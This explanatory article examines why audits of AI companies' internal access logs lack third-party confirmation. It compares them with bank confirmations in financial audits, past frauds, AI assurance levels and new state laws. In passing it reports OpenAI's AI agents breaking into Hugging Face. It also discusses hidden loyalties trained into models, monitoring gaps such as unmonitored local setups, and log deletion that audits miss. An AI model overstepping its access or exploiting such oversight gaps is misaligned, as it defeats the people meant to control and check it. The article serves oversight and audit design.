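# Why audits of AI companies' access records lack third-party confirmation

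## What records does an AI company keep of who uses its models?

AI companies keep access logs, which record who used, copied or changed a model, and when. Each of these actions, whether by a person or a program, is called an access event. The logs matter to outsiders because a company's staff can often use models that the public cannot, and the log is usually the main evidence of what they did. But the company normally writes the log, stores it and decides who may see it. Auditors can check a client's bank balance by asking the bank directly, a procedure known as confirmation, but there is rarely an outside party who can confirm an access log.

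### What insiders can reach

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies these files can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's controls. Running a trained model is called inference. A server loads the weights into its chips' memory, receives a question or instruction (the prompt) and computes a reply. Customers pay for inference but don't get access to the weights.

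A good deal of inference happens inside the company, which is called internal deployment. Some researchers use the term only for systems that nobody outside can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) counts any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. The wider definition suits an auditor better, since staff may be using a released model with fewer restrictions than customers have.

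Staff usually get new models first. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview running in-house from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Some models are intended only for internal use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes one that Anthropic rated somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5.

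Insiders may also be able to use versions of a model without the public safeguards. A released model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and often has a separate classifier, a program that screens prompts and replies and blocks some of them. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions without these safeguards because testers cannot measure a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses to discuss them. Anthropic used such a version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology protocols. The same version would help an employee who intended harm just as readily.

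Insider misuse occurs when a company's staff or leaders use its models for purposes that the company's rules forbid. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the most serious form of this concern in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who tries to seize power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI systems can do the work of those soldiers and officials, a few people with sole control of the best systems need much less cooperation. The paper argues that the head of an AI company could use its models to plan and hack before outsiders knew how capable they were, or could train a hidden loyalty into models that governments later adopt.

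Delaney and colleagues list less dramatic cases that are easier to picture: weapons development, cyberattacks, sabotage of research and theft of model weights. They also cite Anthropic's February 2026 concession that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more security than the company had yet achieved.

### One access event, system by system

In a hypothetical test case, an engineer at an AI company signs in at two in the morning, opens a session with an unreleased model that lacks safeguards, and asks for help with something the company forbids. The engineer has permission to use the model for testing. Before other employees arrive, the engineer or a helper deletes the log entry.

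OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the company's security arrangements in unusually concrete terms. At the time, they ran on Azure, Microsoft's rented computing service.

Staff sign in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, which checks logins and looks for unusual ones. A sign-in record typically holds the account, the time and the device. One sign-in can cover hours of work, so in the test case the record would show that the engineer's account was online at two in the morning, but not which model the engineer then used.

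Permission records show who was allowed to do what. OpenAI built a service called AccessManager, which sends each access request to designated approvers. Access to the storage that holds model weights needs approval from several people, and grants for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. The engineer's grant may date from weeks earlier, and the night's session adds nothing to the record of that grant.

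The prompt then reaches the model server. OpenAI manages its research computing with Kubernetes, software that spreads programs across a cluster of machines, and a company's inference servers can also run on it. The server software can record the account, the model version, the time, the prompt and the reply. The engineer most needs to remove this entry because it links a person to a question.

Storage and network records cover other activity. OpenAI kept its research weights in Azure storage that required authentication, so copying the files might leave a record there. But a server that already holds the model in memory does not need to fetch the files again for each question, so the test case may leave no storage record. OpenAI also blocked outgoing network traffic except to approved destinations, which helps prevent someone from sending weights out of the company. A short exchange with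 an internal server, however, looks much like ordinary network traffic.

Companies commonly copy all these records into a central log store, where the security team can search them together. Having the records in one place helps investigators, but it also makes the store a good target for tampering.

OpenAI's post explains who grants access but not who can alter the resulting records, and the company deliberately withheld details of its detection systems. The last column below therefore describes what is usually true of a company that rents its computing power.

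| System | Who operates it | Who can edit its records or switch them off |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Microsoft, in OpenAI's case | Microsoft writes the entries; the company's administrators control its own copies and how long they last |
| Permission check | The company | Engineers who run the permission service |
| Model server | The company, on rented machines | Engineers who configure the server software |
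| Weight storage | The cloud provider runs the service; the company sets it up | The company's administrators decide whether to record each reading of a file |
| Network | The cloud provider runs the equipment; the company sets the rules | The company's administrators, for the detailed traffic records |
| Central log store | The company's security team | Administrators of the store |

An outside firm is involved in three of the six rows, but that doesn't establish how much it could tell an auditor. A company with its own data centres and its own sign-in system would handle all six itself. The 2024 information is also out of date, because OpenAI reworked its research environment after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions fewer standing privileges and continuing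 work on how the company collects and monitors security logs.

### Existence and completeness

Auditors test a log for existence, meaning that the events it lists really happened, and for completeness, meaning that it lists every event that happened. To test existence, an auditor picks entries from the log and looks for evidence of those events. To test completeness, the auditor starts with events and looks for their entries in the log, which requires a list of events from another source.

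The test case passes the first check because the entry that matters is no longer in the records. An auditor could sample a thousand entries, trace each one to a real session and find nothing wrong.

A single software setting can leave a long gap in a company's logs, even if nobody deletes anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use switched off both the bioweapon classifiers and the logging on the platforms where outside contractors rate Claude's answers. Over the eleven months from May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges this way. These were contractors and the cause seems to have been a mistake, so the episode is not evidence of insider misuse. Anthropic could still give a number for the exchanges, which suggests that some trace of them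 survived elsewhere.

AI companies do not always record the use of their models. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confirm part of its account of a permission bypass because it had no monitoring record to check. Its after-the-fact monitoring did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic has since extended that monitoring to most internal use of its frontier models as agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes new controls to stop employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations", but it is harder to stop an engineer who deliberately tries to get around them.

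A log stores events, and a monitor is a person or program that reads them for signs of trouble, so a company can log a session that no monitor ever examines. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training or inference run in which models used tools. It monitored nearly all the traffic from its internal coding agents. IT Brief Australia put the unmonitored share at less than 0.1%, mostly in bespoke or local setups. That coverage is reassuring for catching a model that misbehaves in the ordinary course of work, but less so for catching a person, who could avoid the monitor by working in a local setup.

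Even complete records help only if someone searches all of them. While investigating cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic scanned its stored transcripts but missed a set that it should have included. Staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

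### The Grok incidents

Twice in 2025, the public had to rely on xAI, Elon Musk's company, to say who had altered the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok. Both cases involved changes to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins.

In February, someone instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had made the change without asking anyone (Newsday, 2025). In May, Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X, including some about baseball and video games, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Nearly two days after the change, xAI said an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that Wednesday and had circumvented the company's review process. The company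 did not say who was responsible, according to an early version of the story carried by WAVY.

Outsiders had some independent evidence of the change. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, asked Grok an unrelated question, got the same talking points, and concluded that someone had hard-coded the response. The other details came from xAI, which said when the change was made and that a lone employee had made it, evading review and acting without authority from above. This account may well be accurate, but a company whose leaders had ordered the change could have published the same statement, and no outsider had a record that would show which had happened.

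xAI promised further checks on staff and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Readers can now see the text that xAI posts there. They still have to trust xAI that the running system uses the same text, and the published version does not settle who ordered an edit.

Golbeck could notice Grok's misbehavior because it happened in public, in front of millions of people. In the test case, the model's replies go to one engineer, so no outsider would see them.

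### What researchers want companies to report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to report on it periodically, by default every three months. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to protect against insider threats. Delaney and colleagues observe that the two laws and the code leave companies wide discretion over what a report contains, and they propose a standard for these reports.

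Under the proposal, a company would report its criteria for giving insiders access to a model, separately for querying it, fine-tuning it (training it further) and handling its weights, with the approximate number of people at each level. It would also report how many people can use versions with reduced safety filters, how it monitors internal access, whether it logs all interactions, and whether it analyses the logs for unusual patterns. Because these details could guide a malicious employee, the company would send them to regulators in a confidential annex.

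Charnock and colleagues discuss similar issues with less emphasis on insiders. Their table of disclosures includes the approximate number and seniority of staff with access, and it lists interaction logging as one possible safeguard. However, the four disclosures they prioritise do not include access. They favour disclosures that pose little burden or risk to the company, such as which model behaviours it monitors and how much of its training pipeline human experts review.

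Neither proposal gives an outsider a way to check the answers. "Do you log all interactions?" is a good question, but the company would also answer yes in the test case, perhaps sincerely. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may find such reports difficult to verify, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written statement can be held against them later. That argument seems fair for claims that later events would expose. It is weaker for a deleted log entry, which may never be discovered, and weaker still if the people who approve the report are misusing the model.

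*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests using internal auditors who report to the board and have wide access to systems. Among other things, they would test whether logging captures the relevant interactions. They would be much more likely than an outsider to notice that an engineer's use of a model was missing from the logs. Their position would be more awkward when checking a chief executive's use, and the paper cites an earlier warning that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

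## How does a third-party confirmation work in a financial audit, and when does it fail?

Financial auditors face a similar problem, since the company they audit also writes its own books. They can check some entries with a confirmation, which is written evidence about a specific item in the company's records that the auditor obtains directly from an outside party, such as the company's bank. The outside party that responds is called the confirming party.

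Robert Montgomery noted the importance of confirming bank deposits and receivables, the amounts that customers owe a company, in his 1912 textbook, long before confirmation was required. The practice became routine in the United States because of a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drugs company whose president had invented a line of trade. In 1940 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, found that about $19 million of the company's $87 million in assets did not exist. The false assets were stock in fictitious warehouses and debts owed by fictitious customers. The auditors had checked the paperwork but had not written to the customers.

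The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's release explaining the current US rules (PCAOB, 2023) describes the profession's 1939 rule on confirmation as a direct response to this fraud. The rule required auditors to confirm receivables with the customers themselves unless they could justify an exemption. From 1942 until the early 1970s, auditors also had to disclose in the audit report when they had not confirmed receivables.

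### The procedure under AS 2310

PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) sets the current rules for confirmation in audits of companies with publicly traded securities, for fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It replaces a standard written when requests and replies went by post.

The auditor first chooses what to confirm. If receivables or cash held by outsiders are significant accounts, the auditor should normally seek outside evidence about them, though not necessarily for every balance. Which balances to confirm depends on how the company manages its cash and on the substance of its dealings with outsiders. For complex or unusual transactions that carry a significant risk, the auditor should also consider confirming the terms. A sale that looks sound in the books can be worthless if the seller has promised in a side agreement to take the goods back.

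The auditor next chooses whom to ask, and that party has to know about the item being confirmed. A customer's accounts clerk, for example, may know which invoices are unpaid but not what the sales director agreed to informally. In choosing, the auditor should also consider anything they have learned about the party's willingness to answer, its motives or its closeness to the company. If the auditor can't find a suitable party, the standard calls for alternative procedures, which are other tests of the same item.

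A confirmation request can be positive or negative. A positive request asks for a reply in every case. Usually it states a figure ("our client's records show that you owe $84,000") and asks whether the recipient agrees. A blank request is a positive request that leaves the figure out, so the recipient has to look it up. This makes the reply better evidence, but fewer people respond. A negative request asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees, and the auditor treats silence as agreement. Silence is weak evidence, because the recipient may have thrown the letter away. Under AS 2310, auditors can no longer rely on negative requests alone. They may use them alongside other tests, for example where an account consists of many small, similar balances and they have good reason to expect few errors.

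The auditor then sends the request directly to the confirming party, which replies directly to the auditor. The company's internal auditors may help with other parts of the work, but they may not select the items, send the requests or receive the replies. If the party mistakenly replies to the company, the auditor has to ask it to send the reply again, to the auditor.

According to the PCAOB, most financial institutions now answer confirmation requests only through a particular electronic intermediary. The auditor must check that the intermediary has working controls against interception and alteration, and consider whether the audited company could override them, for example because it owns part of the intermediary. If the company could override the controls, the auditor must not use the intermediary.

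When a reply arrives, the auditor checks that it is genuine. Warning signs include an unexpected address, a missing signature or no trace of the original request. The auditor then compares the reply with the company's figures. A difference is called an exception, and it may point to a false entry, a weakness in the company's controls or both. To find out which, the auditor generally has to look at outside information, because the company's own explanation isn't independent evidence.

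If the customer doesn't reply, the auditor follows up. If the customer confirms only by phone, that still counts as a nonresponse, because a confirmation has to be in writing. If no written reply arrives, the auditor turns to alternative procedures, such as checking whether the customer later paid the invoice. The auditor can skip these only if the unanswered items would not matter even if all of them were entirely false and, when the auditor tested a sample, the rest of the account contained false items at the same rate.

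For cash and receivables, AS 2310 also lets auditors read the outside party's records directly instead of sending a confirmation letter. The PCAOB considers that this can be at least as persuasive as a confirmation. But in a guide for its members, California's society of accountants (CalCPA, 2026) warns against using a bank login supplied by the client, because the auditor then has no independent assurance that the website is genuine or that the login shows every account.

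### A worked example

Suppose a manufacturer's books show $12.4 million at its main bank on 31 December. The company gives the auditor a reconciliation, a calculation that explains why its books differ from the bank's statement.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Balance on the bank's statement, according to the company | $12,150,000 |
| Plus a deposit that the bank had not yet credited | $400,000 |
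| Minus cheques that the recipients had not yet cashed | $150,000 |
| Balance in the company's books | $12,400,000 |

The auditor finds the bank's address independently and sends a blank request. The request covers the balance of every account in the company's name at the close of 31 December, and details of any loans, guarantees or pledged assets. The bank replies that the company has one account, holding $11,650,000, and that it owes the bank $3 million on a loan taken out in November.

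The exception on the balance is $500,000, the difference between $12,150,000 and $11,650,000. The late deposit and the uncashed cheques cannot explain it, because the reconciliation has already allowed for them. The cause may still be innocent, such as someone at the bank looking up the wrong day, so the auditor asks the bank to check.

Suppose the bank confirms that its figure is correct. If January's transactions show that the deposit and the cheques were real, the company's true cash was $11,650,000 plus $400,000 minus $150,000, or $11.9 million. The books overstate it by $500,000. The auditor also knows that the company's reconciliation contained a false bank balance, and so has reason to distrust other papers from the same office.

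If the auditor had sent a positive request with $12,150,000 already filled in, a busy clerk might have signed it. With a negative request, the auditor could have received no reply and accepted the figure.

### Four conditions

The bank's answer is stronger evidence than the company's own statement because the bank and the auditor meet four conditions. The rules in AS 2310 depend on all four, though the standard does not set them out as a list.

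1. The party holds its own record. A bank tracks its customers' balances for its own business. An outsider who can only consult a copy of the company's file will repeat any error or lie in that file.
2. The company does not control the party, and the party has no motive to mislead. A subsidiary fails on control. An independent customer who has agreed to help disguise a sale fails on motive.
3. The party answers the auditor directly. If the company can touch the request or the reply, it can change them.
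4. The auditor chooses what to ask. A company that picks the accounts can steer the auditor towards the honest ones.

Banks have an unusually strong reason not to exaggerate the balances they confirm. A bank that confirms a balance of $11,650,000 acknowledges in writing that it owes its customer that much. When a customer of the audited company confirms a debt to it, that customer also makes an admission against its own interest. These incentives come from the transaction itself, so they exist before any auditor gets involved.

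Banks and customers that respond to confirmation requests are still not fully independent of the company, since they want to keep doing business with it. When the PCAOB consulted on its rules, one commenter objected that evidence from confirmations is not truly "independent" and asked the Board to remove the word from a related standard. The Board kept it because, in its view, auditors understand the concept well and the word was never meant as a definitive judgment about such evidence.

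### Finding what the books leave out

Confirmation mostly tests whether recorded items exist, because the auditor starts from an entry in the books. If an entry is missing, like the one deleted from the log in the engineer's case, the auditor has nothing to ask a third party to confirm.

Confirmation can get around this, for example when an auditor is looking for debts. A company that wants to look healthier than it is will hide what it owes, so the auditor needs to find loans that the books leave out. In the worked example, nothing in the company's ledger pointed to the $3 million loan, and the auditor found it by asking the bank an open question. Under AS 2310, an auditor who writes to a bank about cash should also consider asking about credit lines, other debts and guarantees.

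An auditor can also write to the company's regular suppliers, including those the company supposedly owes nothing. A supplier with $200,000 in unpaid bills has a good reason to correct a letter that gives the balance as zero.

The PCAOB notes that auditors of banks have typically used negative requests to test the completeness of deposits, which are debts a bank owes its customers. This is one of the better uses of a negative request, since a saver whose balance has shrunk has an obvious reason to complain. But many banks now advise customers not to answer unexpected letters or emails about their accounts, because they could be from criminals.

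All these tests need a list of outsiders that does not come solely from the suspect records. If a bank deletes a saver from its ledger, an auditor who takes names from that ledger will never write to that saver. If a company borrows from a bank it has never mentioned, its usual bank may not know about the loan. CalCPA raises the same concern about automated bank replies, which can confirm that a particular account exists and how much it holds without showing whether the company has other accounts.

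An outside party can help with completeness if its own records cover the missing item and the auditor asks broadly enough to reveal it. A bank can do this for everything that passes through it, but not for the whole company.

### Four frauds and what went wrong

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, claimed that a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands held €3.95 billion at Bank of America. Its auditors had a letter on the bank's letterhead confirming the money. In December 2003, the bank announced that the letter was a forgery and the account did not exist. In a complaint filed against Parmalat that month, the SEC valued the missing assets at about $4.9 billion. The confirmation failed because the auditors had no direct answer from the bank.

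The chairman of Satyam, an Indian computer services company, confessed to a similar fraud in a letter to the board in January 2009. Of the roughly 53.6 billion rupees in cash and bank balances on its books, 50.4 billion, or about $1 billion, did not exist. The PCAOB cites its 2011 case against Price Waterhouse, Bangalore, which had audited Satyam, as an example of two failures. The auditors failed to keep control of the confirmation process, so the weakness was again in how the answers reached them. They also failed to respond adequately when confirmations contradicted other evidence. A better channel would not have fixed the second failure, because even a truthful answer from a bank helps only if the auditor acts on it.

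Peregrine Financial, a futures broker in Iowa, deceived auditors who believed they were writing directly to its bank. Its founder, Russell Wasendorf, described how in a signed confession in July 2012. He had rented a post office box and passed it off as the bank's address. When an auditor's form arrived there, he typed in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and mailed it back. About $215 million of customers' money was missing. The auditors had sent the letters and opened the replies themselves, but the address had come from Wasendorf. The scheme failed when the industry's self-regulator switched to an electronic system that sent requests directly to the bank.

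Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after its auditors, EY, could not establish that €1.9 billion in cash existed. According to CalCPA, fabricated bank confirmations arrived through a chain of intermediaries that Wirecard controlled. That breaks two conditions, because the respondents were not independent of Wirecard and were not the banks themselves. The PCAOB cites a *Financial Times* report from that month that EY may have failed to confirm the cash directly with a bank in Singapore. According to the newspaper's headline, the lapse lasted three years.

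In each case, the real banks had accurate records, and a genuine answer from them would have exposed the fraud. The fraudsters impersonated the bank or put themselves between it and the auditor, which was easier than bribing a banker or breaking into the bank's computers. This suggests that the usefulness of an outside record depends on the auditor having a reliable way to reach it, even when the outsider is honest.

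Other frauds do rely on dishonest outsiders. *A Summary of Research and Enforcement Release Evidence on Confirmation Use* (Caster, Elder and Janvrin, 2008) reviewed SEC enforcement cases and found forged replies that auditors had failed to authenticate, customers who colluded with the company's managers, and side agreements that the parties had concealed. Collusion is hard to detect through confirmation because the reply really comes from the customer and agrees with the books.

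Auditors are also commonly careless. PCAOB inspectors have found auditors at both large and small firms who let the company's staff send requests or receive replies. Some auditors had not considered checking where electronic replies came from. In several fraud cases, the SEC alleged that properly performed confirmations might have uncovered the scheme.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

AS 2310 responds to some of these failures. The old standard presumed that auditors would confirm receivables but had no such presumption for cash, the asset at the centre of all four frauds. AS 2310 extends the presumption to cash.

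A different body, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), sets the audit rules for private US companies. Its predecessor adopted the 1939 rule. On 13 July 2026 the AICPA issued a new standard on confirmations, *SAS 150* (2026). According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA updates audit standards related to external confirmations*, auditors will have to confirm cash held by third parties unless certain conditions exist, and may satisfy this requirement by reading the outside party's records directly. The standard also sets conditions for negative requests. It takes effect for periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, but firms can adopt it earlier. Britain's standard has prohibited negative requests since December 2024, according to CalCPA.

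The international standard, ISA 505, is still under revision. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) discussed a first full draft in September 2026, according to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). The board scheduled its review of a consultation draft for December and planned to open the consultation in February 2027 if it approved the text. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2028 as the target for the final version.

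### How often confirmations catch errors

Although nearly every audit involves confirmation, there is little research on it, and the PCAOB found only limited data when it reviewed the literature for its new standard. Practitioners regard a direct reply from a third party as among the most persuasive kinds of evidence. The research the PCAOB cites is less favorable and includes some signs that response rates are falling. Caster and colleagues concluded that confirming receivables can be an effective way to test whether they exist, but that low response rates and respondents' mistakes limit its value.

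The most direct way to measure whether customers detect errors is to send them wrong balances and see who objects. *An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable* (Yeary, 1975) did this with the customers of a men's clothing shop in Stillwater, Oklahoma, who owed about $73 on average. With the owner's permission and under the name of a local accounting firm, Yeary sent some customers their true balance, some a blank form, and others a balance that was 5% or 20% too high or too low. Customers who ignored a positive or blank request received a second one.

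| Type of request and balance shown | Sent | Correct reply | Wrong reply | No reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive, true balance | 70 | 57 | 0 | 13 |
| Blank | 70 | 38 | 8 | 23 |
| Positive, balance too high | 68 | 33 | 18 | 17 |
| Positive, balance too low | 68 | 30 | 24 | 14 |
| Negative, balance too high | 68 | 13 | 0 | 55 |
| Negative, balance too low | 68 | 13 | 1 | 54 |

(One customer returned the blank form without filling in a balance.)

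Positive requests caught the error less than half the time. Worse, 26% of the customers who received an inflated balance confirmed it, as did 35% of those who received a balance that was too low. An auditor would have accepted those replies as good evidence. Negative requests caught only 19% of the errors, and an auditor would have taken the silence of nearly everyone else as agreement.

Customers noticed larger errors more often. Among those who received an inflated balance, 20 of 34 caught a 20% error, compared with 13 of 34 for a 5% error. Reminders raised the response rate, but the replies they brought in were less reliable. Of the customers with false balances, 20 of the 70 who answered the first positive request confirmed the wrong figure, compared with 22 of the 35 who answered only after a reminder. Most of those who needed a reminder before answering seem to have signed without checking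 the balance.

One shop in a university town is a narrow base for conclusions about auditing, and $73 is not much of an incentive to dig out old receipts. But Yeary also reviews earlier experiments, and they point the same way:

- In 1967, Davis, Neter and Palmer altered code numbers on statements that a Minnesota bank sent its customers. Of those who received positive requests, 91% replied, but only 59% reported the wrong code. Negative requests caught 44%.
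- In work from 1969, Sauls inflated the balances of bank loans by about 10%. Only 13 of 30 borrowers objected. None of the others confirmed the false figure; they simply failed to reply.
- Hubbard and Bullington (1972) worked with a fuel distributor. Positive requests caught 51% of inflated balances and 45% of balances that were too low. Negative requests did somewhat worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.
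- Warren (1973) found the lowest rates, at a credit union: 29% for positive requests and 17% for negative ones. Members were better at spotting errors that would have cost them money.

Practising auditors appear to expect higher detection rates than the experiments found. In a survey reported in *Accounts Receivable Confirmation Usage And Effectiveness*, Armitage found that their estimates were 20 to 40 percentage points higher.

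Confirmation fails when the third party does not reply, even if it has accurate records and no reason to lie. The Journal of Accountancy reported in 1998 that auditors often did not confirm what patients owed to hospitals because too few people replied, and that the federal government and some companies refused confirmation requests as a matter of policy.

Most of the people in these experiments were individuals with small accounts and no bookkeeping department. A bank can look up a balance in a system built for the purpose, so there is little reason to expect it to confirm a false figure as often as a clothing shop's customers did. The research on banks is encouraging, but it doesn't measure what share of false balances a confirmation would catch. Caster, Elder and Janvrin, in *An Exploration of Bank Confirmation Process Automation*, studied records from the largest US confirmation service.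 Fewer than 2% of electronic confirmations contained an error that required a new request, and auditors were almost five times as likely as bank employees to have made it, usually by entering an invalid account number. In China, Guo, Jia and Shentu (2024), in *The effect of audit digital transformation on audit quality*, found that digital bank confirmations significantly improved the quality of cash flow audits.

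## What evidence do audits of AI companies rest on today?

In late 2026, auditors examining an AI company's access log work mostly from records and reports that the company itself produces. They can also test models directly and interview staff. Proposals, laws and trial arrangements multiplied during the year, and they differ mainly in how much they let auditors see inside the company.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

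*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading few. Its cost figures are loose estimates, and its readiness dates for the top two levels assume large investments starting soon.

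| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Deception the audit can miss | Estimated cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Replies from several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company; interviews with key staff | Nearly everything the company states | Any deliberate concealment, including systems the company never mentions | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible already |
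| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; compute allocation records; records of decisions; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | Long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud, anything in systems outside the sample | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | All models in full; detailed logs; internal messages about safety; any system or decision the auditor asks about | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion among several parties, chips altered before delivery | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
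| AAL-4 (very high) | Everything at AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, signed statements from chips and short-notice inspections, with several separate audit teams | That the cryptography is sound and its designers foresaw the likely tricks | Entirely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in the cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Auditors first receive compute records at AAL-2, as the company's own account of how it allocated its machines. At AAL-3 they can attempt compute accounting, which compares the computing capacity a company had with the uses it declares. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower levels will have to take claims about computing on trust. AAL-4 adds tamper-evident logs, which reveal later deletions or alterations, and hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement about its state and the software loaded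 on it.

The engineer's deleted session would be hard to find at most of these levels. An AAL-1 auditor studies how a model answers and may never ask who used it. An AAL-2 auditor who samples the logs can only sample the entries that remain. At AAL-3, the paper's example conclusion is that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size, and one conversation would fall far below any practical threshold.

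AAL-4 is more promising because Brundage and colleagues want it to reveal even fairly small hidden inference jobs and "shadow systems with safeguards removed". But the engineer in the test case used a system that the company had openly set up for testing, so a chip could correctly report that the approved software was running. The tamper-evident log would be more useful, provided it recorded the session.

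The paper also warns of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known product and misses a riskier system elsewhere. The finding about the product may be correct and still give a false impression of the company. The missed system could easily be an unreleased model without safeguards.

### How a SOC 2 report tests access controls

Many technology companies already pay for routine SOC 2 audits, which cover access. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant following AICPA standards gives an opinion on a company's controls over security and, optionally, over related matters such as privacy. OpenAI and Anthropic both provide SOC 2 reports to business customers.

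In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. In both cases, the company first describes the system being examined and asserts that its controls meet the AICPA's criteria.

Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every grant of access to an unreleased model, and requires accounts to be closed within a day of an employee's departure. For a Type 2 report, the accountant asks for a list of the year's grants, picks perhaps 25 and looks for the manager's approval of each. The accountant then samples the personnel department's list of departed employees and compares their last days with when their accounts were closed.

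Both lists come from the company's own systems. The accountant has to consider whether they are accurate and complete, and might watch an administrator run the query, read the filters and compare the number of results with a total from another system. These checks would catch a query that accidentally left out a department, but would not reveal that someone had erased an entry before the query ran.

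The test case could therefore pass, because the sampled grant to the engineer was properly approved. The accountant might also inspect the list of administrators who can alter the logs, but would find no problem there if the engineer's helper belongs on it. A SOC 2 report may not cover the relevant machines at all, because the company defines the system to be examined. For example, a report on a business chat product need not include the research cluster.

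### PwC's assessments of Facebook

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has already used this kind of audit to monitor Facebook. In November 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users about privacy. The resulting order required an independent professional to assess Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC.

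PwC worked from Facebook's description of its controls and its management's assertion that they were effective. The firm interviewed employees, watched procedures, inspected documents and repeated some of the checks itself. In its report on the two years to February 2017, it concluded that the controls had worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information.

By then Facebook had known for more than a year about one of the largest misuses of its users' data. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, had used a personality quiz to collect data on the people who took it and on their Facebook friends, and he passed data to a company connected with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. *The Guardian* reported this in December 2015, and Facebook asked for the data to be deleted. The scandal became widely known in March 2018, when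 Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, spoke to newspapers. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

Facebook's rules at the time let apps collect data about users' friends, so its systems could have recorded the collection as ordinary use. The transfer to Cambridge Analytica happened outside Facebook, and outsiders held the records of it. PwC could in principle have written to app developers to ask what they had done with users' data. But a developer who had broken the rules would have had a strong motive to lie, so the replies would have been weaker evidence than a bank confirmation.

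The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 and tightened the terms of the assessments. An assessor must now gather facts, draw samples and run tests independently, and cannot rely primarily on management's assertions. This is an improvement, but the samples can still come from Facebook's own systems.

The comparison with AI companies is imperfect because Kogan was an outsider who abused access that Facebook offered to developers, while the engineer in the test case is an employee. If anything, the employee would be harder for an assessor to catch, since there may be no newspaper or former business partner who knows about the session.

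### What state laws ask of auditors

Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law, SB 315, also requires developers to publish and annually update a framework covering catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and internal governance. An auditor can compare the company's conduct with that framework.

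The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* that SB 315 sets rules for accessing, retaining and publishing audit results. The coalition mentions no duty to seek evidence from outside the company. Auditors can probably use a company's own documents, systems and staff for most of the work of checking whether it follows its framework.

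California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but lets them decide whether to commission an audit and what evidence it should rest on. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that because companies hold much of the expertise, California lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain powers to check their claims. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model and, unlike Illinois law, does not require annual audits.

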